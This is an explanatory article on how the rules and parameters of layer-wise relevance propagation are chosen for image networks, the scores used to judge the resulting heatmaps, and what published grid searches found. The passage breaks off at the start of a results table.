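# Tuning the settings of layer-wise relevance propagation against explanation quality scores

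## What has to be set by hand in layer-wise relevance propagation?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. If a network gives a photograph a high score for "castle", LRP passes that score back through the network, layer by layer, until it has divided all of it among the pixels. Each pixel's share is its relevance, which is positive if the pixel counted for the class and negative if it counted against it. People usually draw these relevances as a heatmap over the image. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015, and others have since used it on text, video and EEG recordings.

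Before running layer-wise relevance propagation, the user has to choose a rule, or formula for dividing relevance, for every layer. Most rules also contain a number, such as epsilon or gamma, that the user has to set. Different choices give different maps of the same prediction. Most people reuse values from earlier papers, but a few researchers have begun to measure the effects of these choices and to search automatically for the settings that score best on explanation quality.

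### Forward and backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs no settings chosen by hand for a linear model. The model's score is a sum, $f(x)=\sum_p x_p w_p$, of pixel values times weights, and *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) takes the terms of that sum as the relevances. A pixel matters if it is present in the image and the model responds to it. The paper contrasts this with sensitivity analysis, which measures how the score would move if a pixel changed. On a photograph of a scooter, sensitivity analysis highlights the empty street, because drawing motorbike parts there would raise the score. LRP is meant to explain the score the network actually gave.

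A deep network stacks thousands of such sums and bends each one. In the usual design a neuron $k$ adds up what it receives and outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU):

$$a_k=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_j a_j w_{jk}+b_k\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the output, or activation, of neuron $j$ in the previous layer, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant called the bias. The forward pass computes and stores all activations, from the pixels to the class scores. Neuron $j$ contributes $z_{jk}=a_j w_{jk}$ to neuron $k$, and the backward pass uses only these contributions.

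The backward pass begins at the output layer, where the neuron for the class being explained receives its own score as relevance and every other neuron receives zero, as in the tutorial code that TU Berlin hosts. Each neuron then distributes its relevance $R_k$ among its inputs in some proportion to their contributions. Each neuron in the layer below adds up the relevance it receives from all the neurons it feeds, and the process repeats until it reaches the pixels. LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, so it is much faster than methods that run the network repeatedly on altered images.

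The division follows a conservation principle, under which a layer passes on exactly as much relevance as it received, $\sum_j R_j=\sum_k R_k$. The relevances of the pixels then add up to the score, $\sum_p R_p=f(x)$, which is how *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) defines the decomposition. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) adds that the equality holds if the network has no biases or the rule leaves them out; otherwise each bias absorbs some of the relevance, which then never reaches an input.

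Conservation fixes the total and leaves the split open. Three inputs can share a relevance of 3 in endlessly many ways.

### Four rules and one neuron

In this example, a neuron has no bias and three inputs that contribute 3, −1 and 1, so its total is 3. Its relevance is also 3.

The plainest rule, LRP-0, divides in strict proportion. Writing $z_k=\sum_j z_{jk}$ for the neuron's total,

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k .$$

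The three inputs get back 3, −1 and 1, the same amounts they contributed. The amounts can become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the third contribution is −1.9 instead of 1, the total is only 0.1, and LRP-0 splits a relevance of 1 into 30, −10 and −19. These still sum to 1, but they are of little use for understanding the image. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, got poor maps from LRP-0 on both a small three-layer digit classifier and VGG-16, a widely used image network with 16 layers of weights, and they attribute this to division by such small totals. In ReLU networks, LRP-0 gives the same map as multiplying each input by the gradient of the score. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, note that the gradients of deep networks "shatter",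 meaning they vary so erratically from one input to the next that the map turns into speckle.

The epsilon rule puts a small constant into the denominator, with the same sign as the total:

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k+\epsilon}\,R_k .$$

With epsilon at 1, the denominator of the worked neuron rises from 3 to 4, so every input gets three quarters of its LRP-0 share and a quarter of the relevance is lost. The near-cancelling neuron loses far more. Its denominator rises from 0.1 to 1.1, so about nine tenths of its relevance is lost and the 30 drops to 2.7. Epsilon therefore reduces the relevance passed through neurons whose evidence is weak or contradictory, and a larger epsilon leaves less contradiction in the map but conserves less of the total relevance.

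The gamma rule keeps conservation (biases aside) and favours positive contributions. With $z^+$ for the positive part of a contribution,

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{z_{jk}+\gamma z_{jk}^+}{\sum_i \left(z_{ik}+\gamma z_{ik}^+\right)}\,R_k .$$

At gamma 0, the rule is the same as LRP-0. At gamma 1, positive contributions count double, so the neuron divides its relevance in the proportion 6 : −1 : 2. As gamma grows, the negative input's share shrinks toward zero. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* reports that a larger gamma, especially in layers near the input, gives more robust maps that are closer to Shapley values, a game-theory method that averages an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs and takes a lot of computation.

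The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions as two separate pots:

$$R_j=\sum_k \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_i z_{ik}^+}-\beta\,\frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_i z_{ik}^-}\right)R_k ,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1 .$$

Alpha weights the positive contributions and beta the negative ones, and the constraint $\alpha-\beta=1$ keeps the total relevance unchanged. With alpha 2 and beta 1, the worked neuron distributes 6 among its positive inputs, three quarters to the first and one quarter to the third, and −3 to its only negative input. Some authors, such as Nyiri and Gibaru, include the minus sign in beta and write the constraint as $\alpha+\beta=1$, so their "alpha 2, beta −1" is the same setting.

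| Rule and setting | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Epsilon 1 | 2.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Gamma 0.25 | 2.81 | −0.75 | 0.94 | 3 |
| Gamma 1 | 2.57 | −0.43 | 0.86 | 3 |
| Gamma 10 | 2.30 | −0.07 | 0.77 | 3 |
| Gamma without limit; alpha 1, beta 0 | 2.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 4.5 | −3 | 1.5 | 3 |

The second input's relevance ranges from 0 to −3 depending on the row, although the neuron's computation is the same in every row. As gamma grows without limit, the gamma rule gives the same result as alpha 1, beta 0, and at gamma 10 the result for this neuron is already close to that.

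The ranking of the three inputs is the same in every row, but once an input feeds several neurons, the choice of rule can change the ranking as well as the contrast of the map. For example, a second neuron might also have relevance 3 and receive contributions of −2, 4 and 1 from the same inputs. LRP-0 then gives the inputs total relevances of 1, 3 and 2 across both neurons, so the first input ranks last. Alpha 1, beta 0 gives them 2.25, 2.4 and 1.35, so the first input ranks second, just behind the second input.

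### Composites and presets

Early users of LRP applied one rule to the whole network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a gradual shift to composites, which assign different rules to different layers. In the pattern they found across the literature, the fully connected layers near the output get LRP-0 or a very small epsilon, and the convolutional layers below them, which scan the image for local patterns, get alpha-beta with alpha at 1 or 2. The bottom of the network gets either the flat rule, which spreads each neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs, or the box rule.

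The box rule is for pixels only. Pixel values, unlike ReLU activations, can be negative after the usual preprocessing, but they have a known lowest value $l$ and highest value $h$, and the rule builds these bounds into the division:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}-l_i w_{ij}^+-h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'}\left(x_{i'} w_{i'j}-l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+-h_{i'} w_{i'j}^-\right)}\,R_j .$$

It has no number to tune.

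A preset is a published composite with its values filled in. The best known comes from Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, an overview chapter by several of the method's inventors. Bermúdez Schettino (2022), in *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a master's thesis at TU Berlin, sets it out for VGG-16 by layer index, where the index also counts the ReLU and pooling steps between the layers of weights:

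- layer 0, at the pixels: the box rule
- layers 1 to 16, which hold the next six convolutional layers: gamma 0.25
- layers 17 to 30, with the last six convolutional layers: epsilon 0.25
- layers 31 and up, the fully connected part: LRP-0

The reasons for this order concern both the network and the viewer. Nyiri and Gibaru justify the gamma rule in the layers near the input on the grounds that these layers are closest to the map a person will look at, which therefore has to be smooth. In higher layers, the epsilon rule removes noise.

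Even a fully specified preset can leave open how epsilon is scaled. The tutorial implementation of this one multiplies epsilon by the quadratic mean of the layer's denominators, so 0.25 is a relative quantity. If the worked neuron's total of 3 happened to equal that mean, the rule would add 0.75 to the denominator and absorb a fifth of the relevance. Zennit, a software library for LRP, adds epsilon unscaled, so the same 0.25 would absorb one thirteenth. Bermúdez Schettino lists both variants because the bare formula produced patches on some images with relevances several orders of magnitude too large.

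The thesis also covers a second preset, from Eberle and colleagues, that uses only the gamma rule above the pixels and lowers gamma from 0.5 through 0.25 and 0.1 to 0 towards the output. The two published presets therefore differ by a factor of two in gamma for the layers just above the pixels. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show how much the choice of layers for a rule can matter, even when no number changes. On VGG-16, applying the flat rule only in the first layer gives a map of fine local features, while applying it in all the convolutional layers gives a coarse blob that shows roughly where the object is.

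Another setting is whether to canonize the network, which means rewriting the trained network as one that gives the same output for every input but has a simpler structure for LRP. Usually this removes batch normalization, a layer that only scales and shifts activations after training, by folding the scaling and shift into the weights and bias of a neighbouring layer. Canonization can change the explanation even though the function stays the same, because LRP depends on the network's structure. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, cite a case in which two implementations of one function received very different relevances.

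### Why theory leaves the numbers open

Some of the rules can be derived through deep Taylor decomposition, which treats a neuron's relevance as a function of its inputs. It picks a reference point where the neuron's activation is close to zero and credits each input with the change in relevance between that point and the input's actual value. Samek and colleagues sketch how this leads to alpha 1, beta 0. In the worked neuron, reducing the two positive inputs in equal proportion until the total reaches zero lowers their joint contribution from 4 to 1. Each loses three quarters of its contribution, which gives the first input a relevance of 2.25 and the third 0.75. The negative input gets no relevance because it doesn't change.

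But someone had to decide to turn down only the positive inputs. Turning down all three together gives losses of 3, −1 and 1, which is LRP-0. Turning the positive ones down twice as fast as the negative one gives gamma 1. Each rule corresponds to a different way of silencing the neuron, so the derivation replaces the choice of gamma with the choice of a reference point, which is no easier. The derivation also gives no reason to use a gamma of 0.25 in one block of layers and 0.1 in another.

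Researchers chose these settings from experience, mostly by looking at the heatmaps. Samek and colleagues recommend alpha 2, beta 1 because it yields "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps". According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), that setting worked well on CaffeNet, an early image network, while alpha 1, beta 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. For text classifiers, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports good results with a small epsilon and calls the propagation rules heuristic. Kohlbrenner and colleagues write that the best practice had "tacitly emerged, based on humanly observed evidence", and they made the first attempt to evaluate it quantitatively. Three years later, Bermúdez Schettino still found the evidence for the rules mostly qualitative.

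A person judging a map by eye can spot speckle but can't see what the network used. Given several maps of a castle photograph, they will approve of the one that outlines the castle, even if the network relied on the sky and the correct map would highlight the sky.

Nyiri and Gibaru object that users must adjust the settings, or mix rules, for each dataset, and they propose a variant with nothing to tune. It divides by the number of a neuron's inputs instead of by their sum, which removes the small denominators, but conservation then holds only up to a constant factor. The variant is simpler to use, though they have still made a choice on the user's behalf. Sarpong and Commey (2026) go further in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, and argue that none of these methods is free of assumptions.

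The number of possible settings grows quickly. In a grid search on VGG-13, a slightly smaller relative of VGG-16, Pahde and colleagues used only the gamma rule and sorted the layers into four groups: three of convolutional layers and one of fully connected layers. Each group could take one of six gamma values (0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10), which gives $6^4=1{,}296$ combinations, or $2\cdot 6^4=2{,}592$ when each is run with and without canonization. They grouped the layers to limit computation, since gamma can be set separately for each layer. VGG-13 has 13 layers of weights, so trying the same six values in each would produce $6^{13}$, or about 13 billion, maps per image, before counting the canonized versions. Pahde and colleagues mention that one could also canonize only parts of the network. These counts also leave out epsilon, alpha and beta, the choice of where one rule replaces another,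 and the method for merging the relevances of the three colour channels into one value per pixel. For the merging, they used a plain sum on photographs and a different formula on a question-answering task.

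## Which scores are the settings tuned against?

Nobody can rank 1,296 maps of one photograph by eye, and a search has to compare settings over many photographs, so it needs a score, a formula that turns each map into a number. The search averages that number over a set of images and keeps the settings with the best average. The formula has to be quick to compute because the search recomputes it for every setting. A grid search only compares finished scores, so the formula doesn't need a gradient. This suits pixel flipping, which depends only on the order of the relevances, because a tiny change in gamma usually leaves that order unchanged.

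Pahde and colleagues computed six scores for each setting in their grid: one for faithfulness, two for localization, and one each for sparseness, robustness and dependence on the class. Bermúdez Schettino used only pixel flipping.

### Pixel flipping

Pixel flipping tests a map by replacing regions of the image, starting with those the map marks as most important. If the map is right, the class score should fall quickly. Bach and colleagues applied this test to binary images, and Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They used it to compare LRP with two other methods and took LRP's settings from the earlier paper, "without having optimized the parameters".

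In Bermúdez Schettino's version, the image has 224 × 224 pixels and the program cuts it into 784 patches of 8 × 8. It adds up the relevances within each patch and sorts the patches by the result. Then it replaces them in that order, runs the network on the damaged image after each step, and records the class score. The usual summary of the resulting curve is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

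$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\Big)$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, and $L$ is the number of steps. Each term is the drop in the class score so far, so the AOPC is high if the score falls early and stays low. Bermúdez Schettino prefers the area under the curve, for which lower is better, arguing that the AOPC has no natural bound and the area under the curve can't go below zero. The area can't go below zero if the scores are probabilities, but it can if they are raw class scores, which may be negative. With evenly spaced steps, the average height of the curve is $f(x^{(0)})$ minus the AOPC, so both measures rank settings identically.

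The neuron from the previous section, whose inputs contribute 3, −1 and 1, shows what the AOPC measures. Suppose it is an output neuron, so its sum is not cut off at zero. Every rule gives the first input the most relevance, then the third, then the second. Setting them to zero in that order takes the output from 3 to 0, then to −1, then back to 0. The drops from the original output, starting before any input is removed, are 0, 3, 4 and 3, and the AOPC is their average, 2.5. Removing the inputs in random order would give 1.5 on average, and removing the least relevant first gives 0.5.

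The order of the relevances is a good one, but the AOPC is 2.5 for every rule, from LRP-0 to alpha 2, beta 1. Pixel flipping uses only the order, and on this neuron the settings change the relevance values without changing their order. Maximizing the AOPC here would therefore not help choose a value of gamma, since every value gives the same score.

The score does change once a setting reorders the inputs. If the two neurons from the earlier example, with contributions (3, −1, 1) and (−2, 4, 1), form a hidden layer with ReLUs and the output adds their activations, the output is 3 + 3 = 6. LRP-0 ranks the inputs second, third, first, and flipping them in that order takes the output from 6 to 4, 3 and 0, for an AOPC of 2.75. Alpha 1, beta 0 ranks them second, first, third, which takes the output from 6 to 4, 2 and 0, for an AOPC of 3. By this measure alpha 1, beta 0 has the more faithful map,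 and no other order of these three inputs scores higher.

### Faithfulness correlation

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed a faithfulness score that uses the amounts as well as the order. It takes a random set $S$ of inputs, adds up their relevances, replaces them with a baseline value $\bar{x}$, and records how far the output drops. After many such draws it computes the correlation between the two quantities:

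$$\mathrm{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}R_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{S\leftarrow\bar{x}})\Big)$$

All the sets have the same size, which the user chooses. A correlation of 1 means that the drop in the output increases linearly with the relevance removed.

On the single worked neuron, removing one input at a time lowers the output by 3, −1 and 1. LRP-0 assigns exactly those relevances, so its correlation is 1.00. The correlation is about 0.98 with gamma taken to infinity and about 0.99 with alpha 2, beta 1. These gaps are tiny, given that the gamma rule assigns the second input zero relevance and the alpha-beta rule triples its relevance. Epsilon 1 absorbs a quarter of the relevance but still gets 1.00, because it shrinks every relevance by the same factor and correlation ignores scale.

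The two-neuron network gives a stranger result.

| Rule | AOPC | Correlation, one input at a time | Correlation, pairs of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2.75 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Alpha 1, beta 0 | 3.00 | −0.38 | 0.92 |

Removing single inputs makes LRP-0 look far better, but removing pairs makes it look worse, even though the network and the maps are the same in both columns. This happens because the ReLUs make the effect of removing an input depend on which others are already gone. Three inputs are an extreme case, but the set size is a free choice in a real network too, and Bhatt and colleagues add that sampling only some of the possible sets may make the estimate inaccurate.

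The correlation can also be too small to guide the tuning. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, Pahde and colleagues got values near zero, which they attributed to networks being little affected by small changes to the image. They switched to larger replacements and still reported only 0.03 to 0.05 for VGG-16.

### Localization and sparseness

A localization score checks whether the relevance lies where a person marked the object. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, introduced the two that Pahde and colleagues use. Relevance Mass Accuracy is the share of the total relevance that falls inside the marked region $G$:

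$$\mathrm{RMA}=\frac{\sum_{p\in G}R_p}{\sum_{p}R_p}$$

Relevance Rank Accuracy takes as many top-ranked pixels as the region contains and counts how many of them are inside:

$$\mathrm{RRA}=\frac{|P_{\text{top }K}\cap G|}{|G|},\qquad K=|G|$$

Like pixel flipping, Rank Accuracy uses only the order of the relevance values. Mass Accuracy depends heavily on the size of the marked region, since a map that spreads relevance evenly over the image gets a score equal to the fraction of the image that the region covers. This makes raw values hard to compare across datasets. For VGG-16, Pahde and colleagues report Mass Accuracies of 0.64 to 0.77 on ImageNet, where the regions are boxes around the objects, and 0.33 to 0.44 on Pascal VOC, where they follow the objects' outlines.

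Both scores depend on the assumption that the network based its decision on the marked object. Arras and colleagues designed them for computer-generated scenes of simple shapes on a plain surface, where that is plausible. The background carries no information, and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" determines which object matters. They consider localization unreliable on photographs, because a classifier may use the scenery, and a correct map would then score badly. A high score can also mean little. Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3 and a map that highlights the entire digit, which would localize perfectly without showing why the network didn't answer 8.

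Sparseness measures how concentrated the relevance is, usually by the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. With the absolute relevances of $d$ inputs sorted from smallest to largest, $r_1\le\dots\le r_d$,

$$G=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{d}(2k-d-1)\,r_k}{d\sum_{k=1}^{d}r_k}$$

The Gini index is 0 if all inputs have equal relevance and close to 1 if a single pixel among many has all of it. Bhatt and colleagues use entropy for the same purpose, with lower values for more concentrated maps. According to *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024), the case for either score rests on the premise that people find sparser maps more informative because they take less effort to read. The Gini index can be computed from the map alone, so it can't measure faithfulness to the network. Pahde and colleagues tested DenseNet-121, a network with many connections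 between distant layers. Its maps were slightly sparser before canonization than afterwards, because they concentrated on small groups of pixels, but their AOPC, which measures faithfulness, was lower.

### Robustness and dependence on the class

Average sensitivity measures how much the map moves when the input barely does. It averages a distance $D$ between the map of $x$ and the maps of nearby inputs $z$:

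$$\mathrm{AS}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\text{ near }x}\Big[D\big(R(x),R(z)\big)\Big]$$

Average sensitivity is the average distance between the explanation map of an image and the maps of slightly altered versions of it, so lower is better. In practice, researchers add a fixed number of small random disturbances to the image and compute a new map for each. Bhatt and colleagues include only altered inputs for which the network gives the same output, so that only changes in the map that occur without a change in the output raise the score. Maximum sensitivity uses the largest distance instead of the average.

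The near-cancelling neuron from the previous section shows which settings do well on average sensitivity. It had contributions of 3, −1 and −1.9 and a relevance of 1 to distribute, and LRP-0 gave its inputs 30, −10 and −19. If a slight disturbance changes the third contribution to −1.8 and the relevance stays at 1, the shares become 15, −5 and −9, so the map moves by a distance of 18.7. With epsilon at 1 it moves by 0.33. As gamma grows without limit, the movement shrinks to zero, because the first input gets all the relevance both times. A map that was the same for every image would have a perfect average sensitivity of zero.

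The random logit test guards against something close to that. It compares the map for the explained class $c$ with the map for another, randomly chosen class $c'$:

$$\mathrm{RL}(x)=\mathrm{sim}\big(R^{(c)}(x),\,R^{(c')}(x)\big)$$

A logit is a class score before the network converts it to a probability. If the two maps are nearly the same, the method shows what is in the image, not what counted for the class. Pahde and colleagues credit the test to *When Explanations Lie* (2019), which studies why many methods of this type produce such maps. They describe the test's score as a distance, but it has to be a similarity, because their tables mark lower values as better and Excitation Backprop, a method equivalent to alpha 1, beta 0, gets 1.00 on VGG-16.

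The next table shows these scores for the single worked neuron. For Mass Accuracy, the first input serves as the marked region. For the random logit test, the second neuron, with contributions −2, 4 and 1, represents the other class. The similarity measure is the cosine, which ranges from −1 for opposite maps to 1 for maps with the same proportions.

| Rule and setting | AOPC | Faithfulness correlation | Sparseness | Mass Accuracy | Random logit (lower is better) |
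|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | −0.59 |
| Epsilon 1 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | −0.59 |
| Gamma 1 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.86 | −0.29 |
| Gamma without limit; alpha 1, beta 0 | 2.5 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 2.5 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 1.50 | −0.80 |

The sparseness score is best as gamma grows without limit, the random logit score is best with alpha 2, beta 1, and the faithfulness correlation is slightly better with LRP-0 than with the other rules. These rankings don't carry over to a full network. On VGG-16 without canonization, for instance, Pahde and colleagues found alpha 2, beta 1 in the convolutional layers sparser than Excitation Backprop (0.70 against 0.57), the reverse of their order in the table.

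### The scores have settings of their own

The Mass Accuracy of 1.50 in the table is above one, even though the score is meant to be a share, because the negative relevance of the second input lowers the total in the denominator. Arras and colleagues avoid this by requiring a map without negative values, which leaves open how to remove them and how to merge three colour channels into one value per pixel. They found no consensus in the literature and tried ten methods. On the worked neuron, the choice of method matters more than the rule. If negative relevances are set to zero, the Mass Accuracy is 0.75 for every row of the table, because all the rules divide the positive part three to one. If the positive relevances are then squared, as Pahde and colleagues did for the question-answering task, it is 0.90 for every row. With absolute values, it is 0.60 for LRP-0, 0.75 for the gamma rule as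 gamma grows without limit, and 0.50 for alpha 2, beta 1.

Arras and colleagues reported the best-scoring method of merging for each explanation method and each score. They acknowledge that this differs from normal tuning, where researchers choose settings on one set of data and report results on another.

Pixel flipping has the most settings. The first is what to put in place of a removed patch. Early versions used grey, and others use black, the average pixel, random noise, a blurred copy of the image, or inpainting, which fills the gap from its surroundings. Pahde and colleagues chose blurring and Bermúdez Schettino chose inpainting. In the thesis, random noise left the castle photograph looking unlike anything the network had seen, and the curves didn't have the expected shape for any removal order. The noise also has to include negative values, or the test favours positive relevances.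 Inpainting looks more natural, but on a uniform surface it may put back almost what was there, and then the class score hardly changes even if the patch mattered. Bhatt and colleagues list other possible baselines for their correlation, including an input for which the network's output is about zero and the mean of the training data.

Patch size matters because relevances of opposite sign cancel when added up within a patch. A speckled map from LRP-0 can look quite different in 8 × 8 patches than it does pixel by pixel. A map from a large gamma has few negative values, so it changes less.

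Removal order determines which part of the map most affects the score. When the most relevant inputs are removed first, the score depends mainly on the strongest positive relevances. Removing the least relevant first starts with the negative ones, and with a good map the class score should then stay high for as long as possible. On the worked neuron, the output rises from 3 to 4 after the first removal. Because gamma suppresses negative relevance, the two orders probably favour different values of it. Random order is a control whose result shouldn't depend on the LRP settings, and in the thesis it didn't.

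The last choice is the number of steps. Bermúdez Schettino flips several patches at once, in steps of unequal size, to save time and to sample the curve most densely where it should change the fastest. The AOPC formula gives every step the same weight, so uneven steps would make some patches count more than others. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) includes such choices in the definition of the score. Its AOPC has the number of steps $L$ as an index and averages each drop over a stated distribution of replacement values, so two AOPCs with different $L$ or different replacements are visibly different scores.

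Average sensitivity depends on the size of the disturbance and the scale of the maps. Setting epsilon to 1 makes the map of the neuron in the worked example a quarter smaller, which by itself would shorten distances between maps. Pahde and colleagues prevent this by dividing each map by the square root of its mean squared relevance before scoring it.

### Quantus and the cost of scoring

Pahde and colleagues took their scores from Quantus, an open-source toolkit that Anna Hedström, Leander Weber and colleagues released in 2022 and described in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* the following year. It takes a network, a set of images and their maps, and returns the scores. According to *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine several kinds of input, Quantus has six groups of scores: faithfulness, robustness, localization, complexity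 (which includes sparseness), randomization (which includes the random logit test), and axiomatic scores, which check whether a map obeys a formal rule such as conservation. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) made its new quality measure available in Quantus.

A shared toolkit such as Quantus lets two groups compute the same formula, which is hard to ensure when papers name their scores inconsistently. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the mathematical definitions in the literature and found that what one paper calls "robustness" another may call "stability" or even "fidelity". But two groups using Quantus can still get different numbers for the same map if they choose different replacement values, patch sizes or merging methods.

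Some of the scores take much more computation than others. Sparseness and localization need only the relevance map. The random logit test needs one more backward pass, and average sensitivity needs a new map for every disturbed image. Pixel flipping has to run the network again at every step. Bermúdez Schettino's thesis reports about four seconds for computing the LRP explanations and five minutes for pixel flipping, much of it spent on inpainting. Each experiment in the thesis covered 256 combinations of two settings, which at that speed takes about 21 hours on one machine for one composite and one removal order.

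A search that uses several scores also needs a rule for choosing between settings. It can rely on one score, add up weighted scores, or keep every setting that no other setting beats on all scores. Subhash and colleagues argue that the right properties depend on what the explanation is for: a loan applicant needs a short list without false leads, while a scientist studying proteins may accept false leads to avoid missing anything. Pahde and colleagues kept their scores separate and looked at which settings did well on each.

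## What have grid searches found?

Grid search takes a short list of values for each setting, tries every combination, and keeps the one with the best average score. Each added setting multiplies the number of combinations, so researchers tune a few settings and fix the rest beforehand.

In 2022, Bermúdez Schettino ran a grid search over LRP settings, as did Pahde and colleagues, both on image networks of the VGG family. In 2019, Kohlbrenner and colleagues had compared a handful of presets that people had chosen by eye. They didn't run a search, but they were the first to score these presets quantitatively.

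### Presets against single rules

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested whether composites give measurably better maps than one rule in every layer. They compared four versions of the pattern they had found in the literature, setting alpha to 1 or 2 in the convolutional layers and either keeping the alpha-beta rule in the input layer or using the flat rule there.

Their score, a localization ratio $\mu$, works like Relevance Mass Accuracy but counts only positive relevance, and the marked region is a box around the object. A second version corrects for the size of the object:

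$$\mu=\frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}},\qquad \mu_w=\mu\cdot\frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}$$

Here $R$ is positive relevance and $S$ is area, each measured in the box and in the whole image. A map that spreads relevance evenly has a weighted ratio $\mu_w$ of 1. If an object covers a tenth of the image and receives 30% of the relevance, its weighted ratio is 3. An object that covers 80% of the image can't score above 1.25 even if it receives all the relevance, so small objects dominate the average.

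They also checked that their networks base their decisions mainly on the object. They filled either the box or everything outside it with the average colour and recorded the change in the class score. Filling the box lowered the class score more for both networks, most clearly when the object was small. This justifies the explanation quality score for the average photograph, though not necessarily for every one.

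The two networks were CaffeNet, on about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC, and VGG-16, on validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Setting | CaffeNet, weighted | CaffeNet, plain | VGG-16, weighted | VGG-16, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, alpha 2, flat rule at the pixels | 2.72 | 0.532 | 1.90 | 0.714 |
| Composite, alpha 2 | 2.48 | 0.504 | 1.80 | 0.693 |
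| Composite, alpha 1, flat rule at the pixels | 2.60 | 0.535 | 1.70 | 0.690 |
| Composite, alpha 1 | 2.66 | 0.539 | 1.70 | 0.690 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.13 | 0.480 | 1.35 | 0.632 |
| Alpha 2 in every layer | 1.84 | 0.452 | 1.70 | 0.706 |
| Alpha 1 in every layer | 1.49 | 0.403 | 1.61 | 0.699 |
| Relevance spread evenly | 1.00 | 0.322 | 1.00 | 0.547 |

The published VGG-16 results list "alpha 2 in every layer" twice and leave out the composite with alpha 2. In the table above, the row with the higher weighted ratio, 1.80, is assumed to be the missing composite.

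Kohlbrenner and colleagues concluded that using a composite matters more than fine-tuning the numbers in its rules. This holds on CaffeNet, where even the worst composite (2.48) beats the best single rule (2.13). The VGG-16 results support this conclusion much less. Using alpha 2 in every layer gives a weighted ratio of 1.702, almost the same as the 1.704 of the composite with alpha 1. Changing alpha from 1 to 2 inside the composite with the flat rule raises the ratio from 1.70 to 1.90. By the plain ratio, alpha 2 in every layer beats three of the four composites.

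The best setting also depends on which ratio is used, even though both are computed from the same maps and boxes. On CaffeNet, the weighted ratio is highest for the composite with alpha 2 and the flat rule, while the plain ratio is highest for the composite with alpha 1 and no flat rule.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* reports good results for alpha 2, beta 1 on CaffeNet. In this comparison, that setting also beats alpha 1 when every layer uses it (1.84 against 1.49), but alpha 1 is better in the composite without the flat rule (2.66 against 2.48). So the best alpha for the convolutional layers depends on the rules used in the other layers.

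LRP-0 did much worse on VGG-16 than on CaffeNet, which the paper attributes to VGG-16 having more layers in which gradients can shatter. The paper leaves the epsilon rule out of the results because its scores were identical to those of LRP-0, as one would expect when epsilon is only large enough to prevent division by zero. Epsilon changes the map only if it is comparable in size to the neurons' totals, as it was in the first grid search.

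### Gamma and epsilon on fifty axolotls

Bermúdez Schettino's thesis tunes the two presets described earlier on VGG-16, using all 50 validation images of one ImageNet class, the axolotl. In the tutorial preset, the search varied gamma in layers 1 to 16 and epsilon in layers 17 to 30. In the preset with decreasing gamma, it varied gamma separately in layers 11 to 17 and 18 to 24, and kept gamma at 0.5 below layer 11 and at 0 above layer 24. Both searches kept the box rule at the pixels fixed.

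Each setting could take 16 values: zero, and 15 values evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 1. This makes 256 combinations per preset. The thesis concentrates on small values, with only four above 0.1 (0.14, 0.27, 0.52 and 1), because a preliminary search by eye had shown that most changes happen near zero.

The program scored each combination by pixel flipping with inpainting, using the relevance maps for the true class. A smaller area under the curve is better when the most relevant pixels are removed first, and a larger area is better when the least relevant are removed first.

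| Preset | Removal order | Best values | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | Most-relevant-first | gamma 0.27, epsilon 1.0 | 243 |
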